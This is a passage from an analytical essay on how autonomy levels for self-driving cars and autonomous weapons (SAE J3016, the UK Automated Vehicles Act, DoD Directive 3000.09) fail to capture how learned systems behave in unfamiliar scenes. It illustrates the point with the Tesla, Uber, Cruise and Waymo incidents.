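A stricter definition of the ODD does not solve the problem. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) quotes the international standard ISO 34503, in which the ODD covers the conditions where a system "can perform the dynamic driving task safely". By this definition, if the car cannot handle the tanker, the scene was outside the ODD. But nobody could have drawn that boundary beforehand, and the car cannot enforce it. J3016 defines the ODD by what the manufacturer designed the system for, so a car can check the boundary, but there may be dangerous scenes inside it.

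The ODD is still useful for learned systems. A rule against driving in snow removes a whole class of unfamiliar images, and a manufacturer that finds a failure can tighten the limits the next day. Developers can also add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, though J3016 does not require one and the detector will miss some of them.

### The argument over Level 2

Canellas and Haga object most strongly to Level 2. They wrote after six fatal accidents with automated vehicles, five of them in Teslas they class as Level 2. Manufacturers had responded by pointing to inattentive drivers. Under J3016, a Level 2 driver performs whatever part of the driving task the system does not, supervises the system, decides when to switch it on or off, and takes over immediately when necessary. Canellas and Haga call this a textbook case of giving people the leftovers, the practice Bainbridge criticized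 in 1983.

Canellas and Haga compare the driver to one member of a two-person team in which only the teammate has the instructions for the job. The other person is told that the teammate may stop at any point without warning, that they must then finish the job at once, and that any failure will be entirely their fault. Canellas and Haga argue that the driver's tasks likewise do not fit together. To know when switching the system off is "appropriate", a driver would have to know what the system is missing, and much of that is hidden.

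A court can hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between a missing precaution and the kind of accident that happened. Since researchers had warned for nearly 70 years against relying on people to monitor machines, Canellas and Haga consider these accidents foreseeable and reject the idea that only the drivers were to blame.

The standard reply is that J3016 is a vocabulary. SAE International states in the 2021 edition that the standard imposes no requirements and implies no judgment about performance. It can be used to show that a feature does not meet the definition of Level 4, but not that the feature is unsafe. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, likewise describes common terminology as J3016's original contribution. On this view, J3016 does not cause bad Level 2 designs.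 A manufacturer can add a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road, and J3016 mentions that such monitoring is mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3.

The reply is a fair defense of SAE International, but not of the regulators who adopted its levels. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, made them its standard categories, and Canellas and Haga report that Level 2 was the highest level many states allowed without formal regulation. The criticism applies best to this regulatory use, because a definition has practical consequences once a law or an agency uses it to decide which cars need approval, whatever it was intended for.

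Learned systems make the leftover tasks even harder. J3016 explains that the driver must supervise a Level 1 or 2 feature because it cannot recognize or respond to some events. The manual for the rule-based lane keeper can list many of these events, such as driving on roads without lane markings. Nobody can write a complete list for the learned one, so the driver is also responsible for handling events that the manual does not mention.

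### Adding conditions and readiness, or using fewer categories

Researchers who find the levels too coarse have proposed adding to them. Betz and colleagues point out that one Level 4 vehicle may be able to drive at night and another may not, and that a one-of-a-kind research car can have the same level as a commercial taxi. They keep the SAE level as a measure of who is responsible and attach a short code for the ODD, for example:

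4 | US | ★ | H+ | NR | v3 | none

This describes a Level 4 system for highways in the United States, including construction sites. It can drive in any traffic, by day or night, on dry or wet roads without ice, at up to 60 kilometers per hour, with no further restrictions. A separate readiness scale, adapted from the one NASA uses for space technology, measures development progress. At steps 3 and 4, the system works in simulation. Step 5 requires a complete vehicle, and step 6 requires vehicles on the road.

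For learned systems, this is a clear improvement on the level alone, since it shows whether anyone has tried the system outside a simulator, though not how varied the trials were. The code also leaves out unusual scenes. To keep it short, Betz and colleagues assume that a system approved for a type of road can handle all the markings, signs and surfaces that usually occur there. The mirrored tanker is unusual, so it may be outside the training data even though it falls within the code.

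Others want fewer categories. The driving technology company Mobileye classifies cars by whether the driver must watch the road, whether the driver must hold the wheel, whether there is a driver at all, and whether the car must be able to stop safely by itself. Warg and colleagues list the four categories this produces: eyes on and hands on, eyes on and hands off, eyes off and hands off, and no driver. In the third, the car has to stop safely by itself if the driver does not respond. This removes the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, and also the case in which a distracted person is the last safeguard. A driver may still have to help after the car has stopped, for instance if a police officer is directing traffic by hand.

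The safety engineer Philip Koopman also proposed four categories, which Warg and colleagues summarize as driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. In vehicle testing, a trained safety driver sits in a car that is expected to behave dangerously at times. A prototype would be in a different category from a finished product, whereas J3016 gives both the same level. Koopman would also limit supervised automation to lane keeping and speed control on highways, because an ordinary driver is unlikely to correct a bad turn at an intersection in time. Of these proposals, Koopman's comes closest to classifying cars by how much people know about their behavior.

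Simpler names might reduce confusion about what cars can do. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues cite a survey in which 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 car was on sale there. Euro NCAP, which publishes crash ratings, uses only the terms assisted, automated and autonomous driving. After reviewing these schemes and holding a workshop with seven experts, Kim and colleagues concluded that a clearly better taxonomy would be hard to produce. The experts wanted clarity about roles and capabilities, but a scheme can be clear to drivers without providing any information about how a network behaves in unfamiliar scenes.

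### The British alternative

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a legal test of whether a vehicle is self-driving instead of levels. The manufacturer must have designed or adapted the vehicle so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government applies the test to the places and circumstances in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself.

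Under J3016, a manufacturer can call a feature Level 4 because it designed the feature to be Level 4. The Act also requires the government to be satisfied that the vehicle can do what its manufacturer intends. The government must set out safety principles that aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and monitor how the vehicles perform after authorization. It can change, suspend or withdraw an authorization.

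Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat may also be a "user-in-charge" while an authorized feature is driving, which means they are in a position to control the vehicle but are not controlling it. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car issues a demand to take over, the immunity ends after a set period. A company, the authorized self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. Other vehicles can have features that need no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator oversees their journeys.

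For a learned system, the important requirement is capability, because it gives regulators a reason to ask for evidence from unfamiliar scenes and to ask again after retraining. The Act does not specify how much evidence is enough, and it has no separate rules for learned driving. It also sets only one main threshold, and both hypothetical lane keepers fall below it because each needs a driver to watch the road.

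## Vehicles whose level described them badly

A level can describe a vehicle badly in three ways. The company may declare a level that does not fit the vehicle. The level may be right, but people may not do what it assigns to them, as when a Level 2 driver watches a film. Or the level may be right and people may do their part, but the vehicle fails in a way the level was never meant to describe. Regulators can check and correct declared levels, and companies can monitor drivers, but neither remedy helps in the third case.

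### Tesla's two descriptions of one system

Tesla sells an advanced driving feature called Full Self-Driving (FSD) alongside its simpler driver assistance system, Autopilot. In October 2020, the company began giving a test version of FSD to a limited number of employees and customers. In January 2021, chief executive Elon Musk told investors he was "highly confident" the car would drive itself more reliably than a human within the year (Insurance Journal, 2021).

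Tesla's lawyers described FSD differently to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing autonomous vehicles. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that a November 2020 letter listed what FSD could not recognize or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. A December letter added that the feature would still be Level 2 after its release to all customers. Tesla also wrote, in a passage quoted by The Deep Dive, that it did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task. The DMV's memo of a March 2021 call with Tesla representatives, including an Autopilot engineer, noted that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality".

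Whether Level 2 was the wrong level is hard to settle. According to a news report on the site techyes, the DMV held several demonstrations, consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and agreed with Tesla that FSD was Level 2. In one demonstration, the DMV found that the car could not safely do all the driving on its own. But that is also true of many Level 4 prototypes, which is why they carry test drivers. J3016 assigns levels by the manufacturer's intent, so FSD was Level 2 if Tesla meant drivers to supervise it permanently, as the letters suggested, and a Level 4 prototype if Tesla was developing it to drive alone, as Musk's promises suggested.

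There is stronger evidence that people departed from their assigned role. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and checks on driver attention. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It also opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked. In October 2024, it began investigating FSD after crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. In a letter for that investigation, NHTSA calls FSD a "partial automation system" and takes its definition of the driving task from J3016.

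California's case against Tesla concerned its product names. In December 2025, the California DMV ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It gave Tesla a chance to correct this before imposing a penalty. In February 2026, the department reported that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses. Tesla now sells the other feature as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The new names describe the driver's job more accurately, but a buyer can't learn from them which scenes the software handles badly.

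### What the declared level decides

The DMV had written to Tesla to make sure the company was not testing without a permit, according to Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will Always Be a Level 2*. California's permit rules covered vehicles designed to drive without active supervision. A company with a permit had to train its test drivers, report every collision, and file a yearly count of the times a driver had to take over or the system disengaged. Level 2 features needed no permit, so Tesla could let customers try unfinished software on public streets without sending the state any of those records.

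A vehicle's level also affects which crashes companies must report to the federal government. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. As first written, it required a report on a Level 2 car only if the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. For Levels 3 to 5, companies also had to report crashes that caused only minor damage. NHTSA relaxed some of these thresholds in 2025 but kept the distinction between Level 2 and the higher levels.

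Suppose a car scrapes a parked van at walking pace and causes $3,000 of damage. The operator of a Level 4 taxi must report the crash to NHTSA, but the manufacturer of a Level 2 car does not have to and may never learn of it. Dividing the number of reports by the number of cars therefore makes Level 4 look worse than it is compared with Level 2.

These rules give companies a reason to prefer the lower level. In December 2016, Uber tested cars on San Francisco streets without a permit, arguing that they were not autonomous because an employee had to supervise them. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took its cars to Arizona. Of the four companies, Uber most clearly declared the wrong level, because it was openly developing cars that would not need the employee.

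### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, regarded the system as Level 4 in intent because Uber was developing it to drive itself on routes the company had mapped (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies.

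The car was within the limits Uber had set for testing. It was traveling a mapped route on a dry, lighted road at about 71 kilometers per hour, and Uber's limit was 72. Its sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and braking as hard as the road allowed would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds. The software spent most of the time between detection and impact changing its classification of her.

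| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
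| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The reclassifications mattered because the software discarded an object's past positions each time. Those positions would have shown something moving steadily sideways toward the car's lane. Without them, the software predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and an unknown object to stay where it was. It assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

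The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for nothing, so it had programmed a one-second delay in which the software would check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 kilometers per hour.

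The operator had been looking down toward her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber, which had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash, and whose supervisors rarely watched the video of the operators. The investigators described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the inattention that sets in when a machine seldom fails. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people monitor such machines badly.

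Level 4 was the right level here, and the operator did not do her job. But the label was misleading about what kept people safe, because it describes a system that needs no one to watch the road, and this prototype needed someone watching all the time.

### Cruise in San Francisco

A finished Level 4 car has no such operator and must bring itself to a safe stop. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street during a maneuver meant to do this. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events using reports that Cruise had commissioned from a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

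The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their light turned green. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. The Cruise software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, so the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing that lane. She got clear, but then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan now indicated a possible collision, but the software did not account for it.

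The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. If the car had braked at that moment, it would have missed her. Instead it sped up slightly, and about half a second passed before the software sent a braking command. The car hit her at about 30 kilometers per hour, ran over her and stopped.

The collision software recorded an impact from the side, and the car began to pull over out of traffic. It moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 meters at up to 12 kilometers per hour. It stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Without the wheel slip, it might have gone on for 30 meters. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving.

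Cruise's car was correctly classified as Level 4 only in the sense that nobody on board helped drive it. The level did not indicate whether the car's emergency maneuver was safe with a person under the wheels. Koopman points out that J3016 does not guarantee that a "minimal risk condition" actually minimizes risk. The car had already stopped once, and staying there would have been much safer. Exponent found no faulty hardware or software, and acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

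NHTSA was already receiving reports about Cruise under the Standing General Order, and opened an investigation into how the company's cars behaved around pedestrians. In October, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should stay still.

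### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo also describes its driverless taxis as Level 4. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a taxi that had stopped beside a school bus. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the taxi then drove around the front of the bus, past its extended stop arm, while children were getting off.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no known trouble until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this behavior. It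 updated all 3,067 affected cars in November.

The cars were correctly classified as Level 4 before the August update, after it, and after the repair, so no one could have detected the change from their level.

The illegal passes continued after the repair. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district counted at least 19 in the first months of the school year, five of them after Waymo told the district in a November 5 letter that the updates were in place. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had installed the updates.

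One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. J3016 allows a Level 4 car to get advice from a remote assistant, so the level was still right, but someone reading "Level 4" would hardly expect a person in another state to be the last check on whether the car stops for a school bus.

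### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also had trouble with construction. In April 2026, six of them drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the cars' failure to recognize the zones, to their giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and resumed service that month.

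Waymo's cars were involved in another 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide and recalled its fleet of 4,488 cars, but it had no final repair by the end of November.

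Again, the level was correct but did not indicate the risk. Removing freeways from the cars' operational design domain (ODD) immediately made the roads safer. But to keep its cars out of lanes closed off by cones, Waymo had to give up all driverless freeway travel, including the great majority of miles that the cars drove without trouble.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, to regain freeway access, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. No autonomy level would have suggested this requirement, which is based on how the cars behave in particular scenes. Emergency vehicles and construction zones were also on the list that Tesla had sent to the same department six years earlier. Tesla's Level 2 system and Waymo's Level 4 system had difficulty with the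 same things, but the Tesla had a driver who was supposed to be watching.

### A low average with failures in rare scenes

Waymo's own analysis still indicates that its cars are safer on average than human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that over 271 million driverless miles (about 437 million kilometers), the cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. These figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, or roughly 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

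TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports similar results from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles. The two comparisons both show a large advantage for Waymo, but their percentages need not match because they count different kinds of crashes.

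A car can have a good average crash rate and still behave badly in rare situations, because they hardly affect the average. Suppose a car drives one mile in 10,000 near closed lanes and is 100 times as likely to crash per mile there as elsewhere. This raises its overall crash rate by only about 1 percent. An analyst who looked only at the total would probably miss the danger to road workers.

Injury statistics also leave out close calls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus behavior in its 2025 recall or from the closed freeway lanes, so those events add nothing to its injury count. The Standing General Order doesn't require Waymo to report them either, because it covers crashes. Bus cameras, police citations, bystanders' videos and Waymo's own monitoring revealed them. A regulator that relied on the level and the crash rate would have had no reason to act until someone was hurt.

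The record is therefore evidence that Waymo's cars have a low injury rate on the roads they have mostly driven. It is much weaker evidence about how they behave in places where they have driven little or where the layout has just changed. Cruise's cars were also Level 4 and drove in the same city, so Waymo's low injury rate cannot be credited to Level 4 itself.

### Learned parts and written assumptions

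The two cases investigated in the most detail do not divide into strange failures from learned components and predictable ones from written rules.

In Tempe, the repeated reclassification looks like what a learned classifier does with an unfamiliar object, in this case a person walking beside a bicycle at night. But people wrote the rules that made the reclassification so dangerous. Under those rules, the software discarded an object's past positions when it was reclassified, treated an unknown object as stationary, and waited a second before braking. An engineer could have found the danger by reading the rules and asking what would happen if the classification kept changing. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The revisions included keeping an object's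 past positions after a reclassification.

Cruise's case had the same mixture. Koopman attributes the car's acceleration toward the woman to a machine-learned prediction. The maneuver that dragged her followed from a design assumption that a car should clear the road after certain collisions. That assumption is sensible after a scrape along the door, but it became dangerous when the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, partly because the car's body hid the woman from its laser sensors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car was wrong about its location.

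In both crashes, one part of the software produced a wrong answer in an unusual scene, and a written rule treated that answer as reliable. This matters when comparing learned systems with fixed-rule automation, because most real vehicles combine the two. Neither testing the learned part alone nor checking the rule alone would have shown both how often mistakes would reach the rule and what the rule would do with them.

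Waymo's failures are harder to attribute to either learned models or engineers' decisions. The school bus fault arose when a new prediction method interacted with an older feature, and predictions of this kind usually come from learned models. The choice to clear the road instead of waiting looks more like a priority that engineers set, and the repair changed it. Waymo attributes the freeway closure failures to both a recognition failure and an incorrect ranking of hazards. Neither recall report identifies which parts were learned, and the form has no question about this.

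In 2024, Tesla replaced much of FSD's hand-written driving code with a neural network trained on video, in cars that were already on sale. That changed how engineers could inspect the system and predict its mistakes, but FSD remained Level 2, with the same crash-reporting rules.

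## Autonomy categories in defense policy

The US military classifies weapons by a single function, choosing targets. A drone can take off, navigate and land without help and still be in the least autonomous class if a person chooses its targets. The classes come from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive's core stayed the same. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the update, told reporters that it made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense).

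### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can choose targets and use force against them without further input from an operator. This class includes *operator-supervised* autonomous weapons, which are designed to let an operator step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

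A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that its makers intend to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Almost everything else can be automatic, including finding, identifying and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering to the target. A homing missile that starts searching for its target after launch is also semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely the missile will detect only the selected targets.

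The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, ended with "by a human operator". The 2023 text leaves out "human", but this changes little because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

None of these definitions depends on how the software recognizes a target. Imagine a helicopter whose camera system draws a box around a vehicle and labels it "missile launcher". The software might measure the vehicle's length and heat and compare them with a table engineers wrote, or it might use a trained network. Both versions are semi-autonomous because the crew decides whether to fire. If the network's training data included no fuel trucks half covered in snow, it may label one a launcher, and a crew with ten seconds to decide may believe the label. The semi-autonomous category ensures that someone has a chance to catch the error, but it doesn't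 measure how often the software makes such errors.

### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. The Pentagon's under secretary for policy, its under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

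| Type of weapon and use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode intended to be autonomous | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised, attacking only objects, to defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised, attacking only objects, to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Exempt |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming | Exempt |
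| Any other autonomous weapon, supervised or not | Required before development and again before use |

Exempt weapons still go through legal review, testing and the ordinary procedures for buying weapons.

The exemptions make sense as a guide to how severe a weapon's mistakes could be. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship has to react faster than people can, and it fires at objects near what the military is defending. A drone that hunts vehicles across a province can do more harm to bystanders. But the table is a poor guide to how often a weapon will make mistakes, because a ship's gun is exempt from senior review whether it follows a written rule about speed and heading or uses a trained network to tell missiles from airliners.

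The exemptions have also changed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted supervised weapons only when they defended crewed installations and platforms, and excluded "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text limits these weapons to attacking equipment and adds the defense of uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from choosing new targets if they lost their radio link. The 2023 exemption has no such clause, but it excludes any weapon with a mode intended for autonomous use.

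Modifying an approved weapon can trigger a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A weapon approved for deserts, for example, might need a new review before it is used in a city, even if its class stays the same. The directive does better here than J3016, in which retraining a network need not affect the level.

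It is hard to decide what counts as a substantial difference. When developers retrain a network on new images, the weights change but the program code may not. One official could regard the result as the same algorithm with better data, while another could call it a new algorithm because the weapon now responds differently to thousands of scenes. The directive does not specify which interpretation is correct.

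### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online security law and policy journal Just Security, reports that the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

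The rule does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding to send a weapon to an area for 30 minutes because only enemy radars are operating there. The weapon could then choose among the radars on its own.

Other provisions make the requirement more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Before approving a weapon, the senior reviewers must verify that the training, procedures and controls have been shown to work.

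Limits on a weapon's operating time and area work roughly like a car's operational design domain (ODD), and they have the same weakness. A network may behave well in most of the permitted area but badly in front of one unusual building, and checking that the weapon is within its limits would not reveal this.

The commander's judgment also depends on knowing what the weapon will do. The commander can at least learn the rule if the weapon follows a written one, but has only test results for a weapon whose behavior was learned in training, and those results are informative about situations like the ones tested.

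### What the testing rules cover

The directive's testing section addresses generalization beyond training more directly than its autonomy classes do. The section applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. It refers to "AI capabilities" rather than "machine learning", a narrower term.

All of these weapons must undergo realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". For weapons with AI, testers must also check that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new input data. This last requirement, which was not in the 2012 testing section, is useful for learned systems because it allows for failures that appear only after the weapon is in use. Reprogramming helps developers repair these failures,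 but the first one may already have killed someone.

The mention of adaptive adversaries matters because distribution shift in war is often deliberate. Suppose a network mistakes an ordinary truck for a missile launcher once in 1,000 cases, but half the time if the truck carries long pipes under a tarpaulin. If one truck in 1,000 carries pipes, the network misidentifies about 0.15 percent of trucks. If an enemy discovers the weakness and loads pipes onto one truck in five, the network misidentifies about 10 percent, even though the weapon has not changed. A car company can estimate how often its cars will meet snow, but a weapon's opponents choose some of its inputs because it handles them badly.

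Some of the rules fit hand-written software better than learned software. After the initial tests, they require further testing of any new or revised "operating state". An operating state is the weapon's status, and a *state transition matrix* describes how the weapon can move between states. For example, a missile might have four states: search, track, attack and abort. It can go from search to track, and from track to attack, but never directly from search to attack.

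Suppose the missile starts to track an object when its network scores the object's resemblance to a tank above 0.9. Developers retrain the network, and a certain kind of farm tractor now scores 0.93 instead of 0.4. The missile still has the same four states and the same permitted moves between them, so a tester who looked only for changes in the matrix would find none, even though the missile now tracks these tractors. A separate rule partly covers this gap by requiring appropriate tests after any change to the system to check that critical safety features still work, but whether those tests would include a tractor depends on the tester.

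Before a weapon that needs senior review enters use, the reviewers must also verify that there is a system for monitoring "changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. This comes close to describing distribution shift. The provision is probably the directive's most valuable one for weapons that use machine learning, and it does not depend on how much a person does during an attack. But it applies only to weapons that go to the senior reviewers. Semi-autonomous weapons with the same neural network are covered by a more general requirement to watch for changes in their design or environment that call for more tests.

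The directive also requires weapons to meet the department's ethical principles for AI. One principle is that AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and that developers should test its safety and effectiveness "within those defined uses". On a narrow reading, this limits testing to the conditions where the weapon is supposed to work.

The Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines, according to officials cited in a report by Congress's watchdog (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

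### The case against levels

Four months before the first version of the directive, the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, recommended that the military stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), has a section titled "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they did not help with design.

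The task force objected mainly that no vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. An uncrewed aircraft may hold its course automatically while a person controls its camera and software checks its engine. Ten minutes later, the person may be flying it by hand. Because each function has its own division of work between person and computer, the aircraft can be at several levels at once, and these divisions change during the flight.

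The task force also thought that people had misread the early research. Sheridan's levels described how a person and a computer were interacting at a given moment, but military planners had turned them into a development plan, as though each level were a harder technical achievement than the one below. Programs then focused on building particular computer functions instead of on what people and machines together needed to accomplish. According to the task force, this produced brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions but break down in others. The military then had to assign more people to make up for what the machines could not do.

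The task force proposed examining each design from three viewpoints instead:

- *Who uses the automation.* A vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander have different jobs, and software can help with each. More automation for one of them can create more coordination work for the others.
- *When it operates.* Planning, takeoff, the main part of the mission and the return may each call for a different division of work, and so may a sudden change of plan.
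- *What the design gives up.* The task force listed five trade-offs: best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones, efficient use of a plan against noticing that the plan no longer fits, central against distributed control, local against global views, and short-term against long-term goals.

The trade-off between performance and resilience is the most relevant to generalization. The task force pointed out that an algorithm can be optimal only for situations that people understand well or have modeled completely, and that improving it for those situations can leave the whole system less able to handle surprises. Its example was surveillance by uncrewed aircraft. The military had planned for 20 continuous patrols and later wanted 85, which exceeded what the system was built for, and it was not uncommon for a single patrol to need 170 people. The task force called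 for a formal measure of brittleness but did not supply one. Such a measure would be much more informative about an unfamiliar situation than a level of autonomy.

The framework also reflects the technology of its time. The task force reassured commanders that an autonomous system's software contains designed limits on what the computer may do, and that designers fix how independent a vehicle can be. Developers of a weapon that uses machine learning can still limit where it flies and which commands it can send to the warhead, but they do not write the rule that determines which images lead to those commands.

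The directive's classes avoid part of the task force's criticism. They apply only to selecting and engaging targets, so differences in automation between a vehicle's navigation and its camera do not affect the classification. They also do not imply that an autonomous weapon is more advanced than a semi-autonomous one. The task force's complaint about changes during a mission still applies, since some weapons can switch classes with a change of mode.

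### Scoring the environment as well

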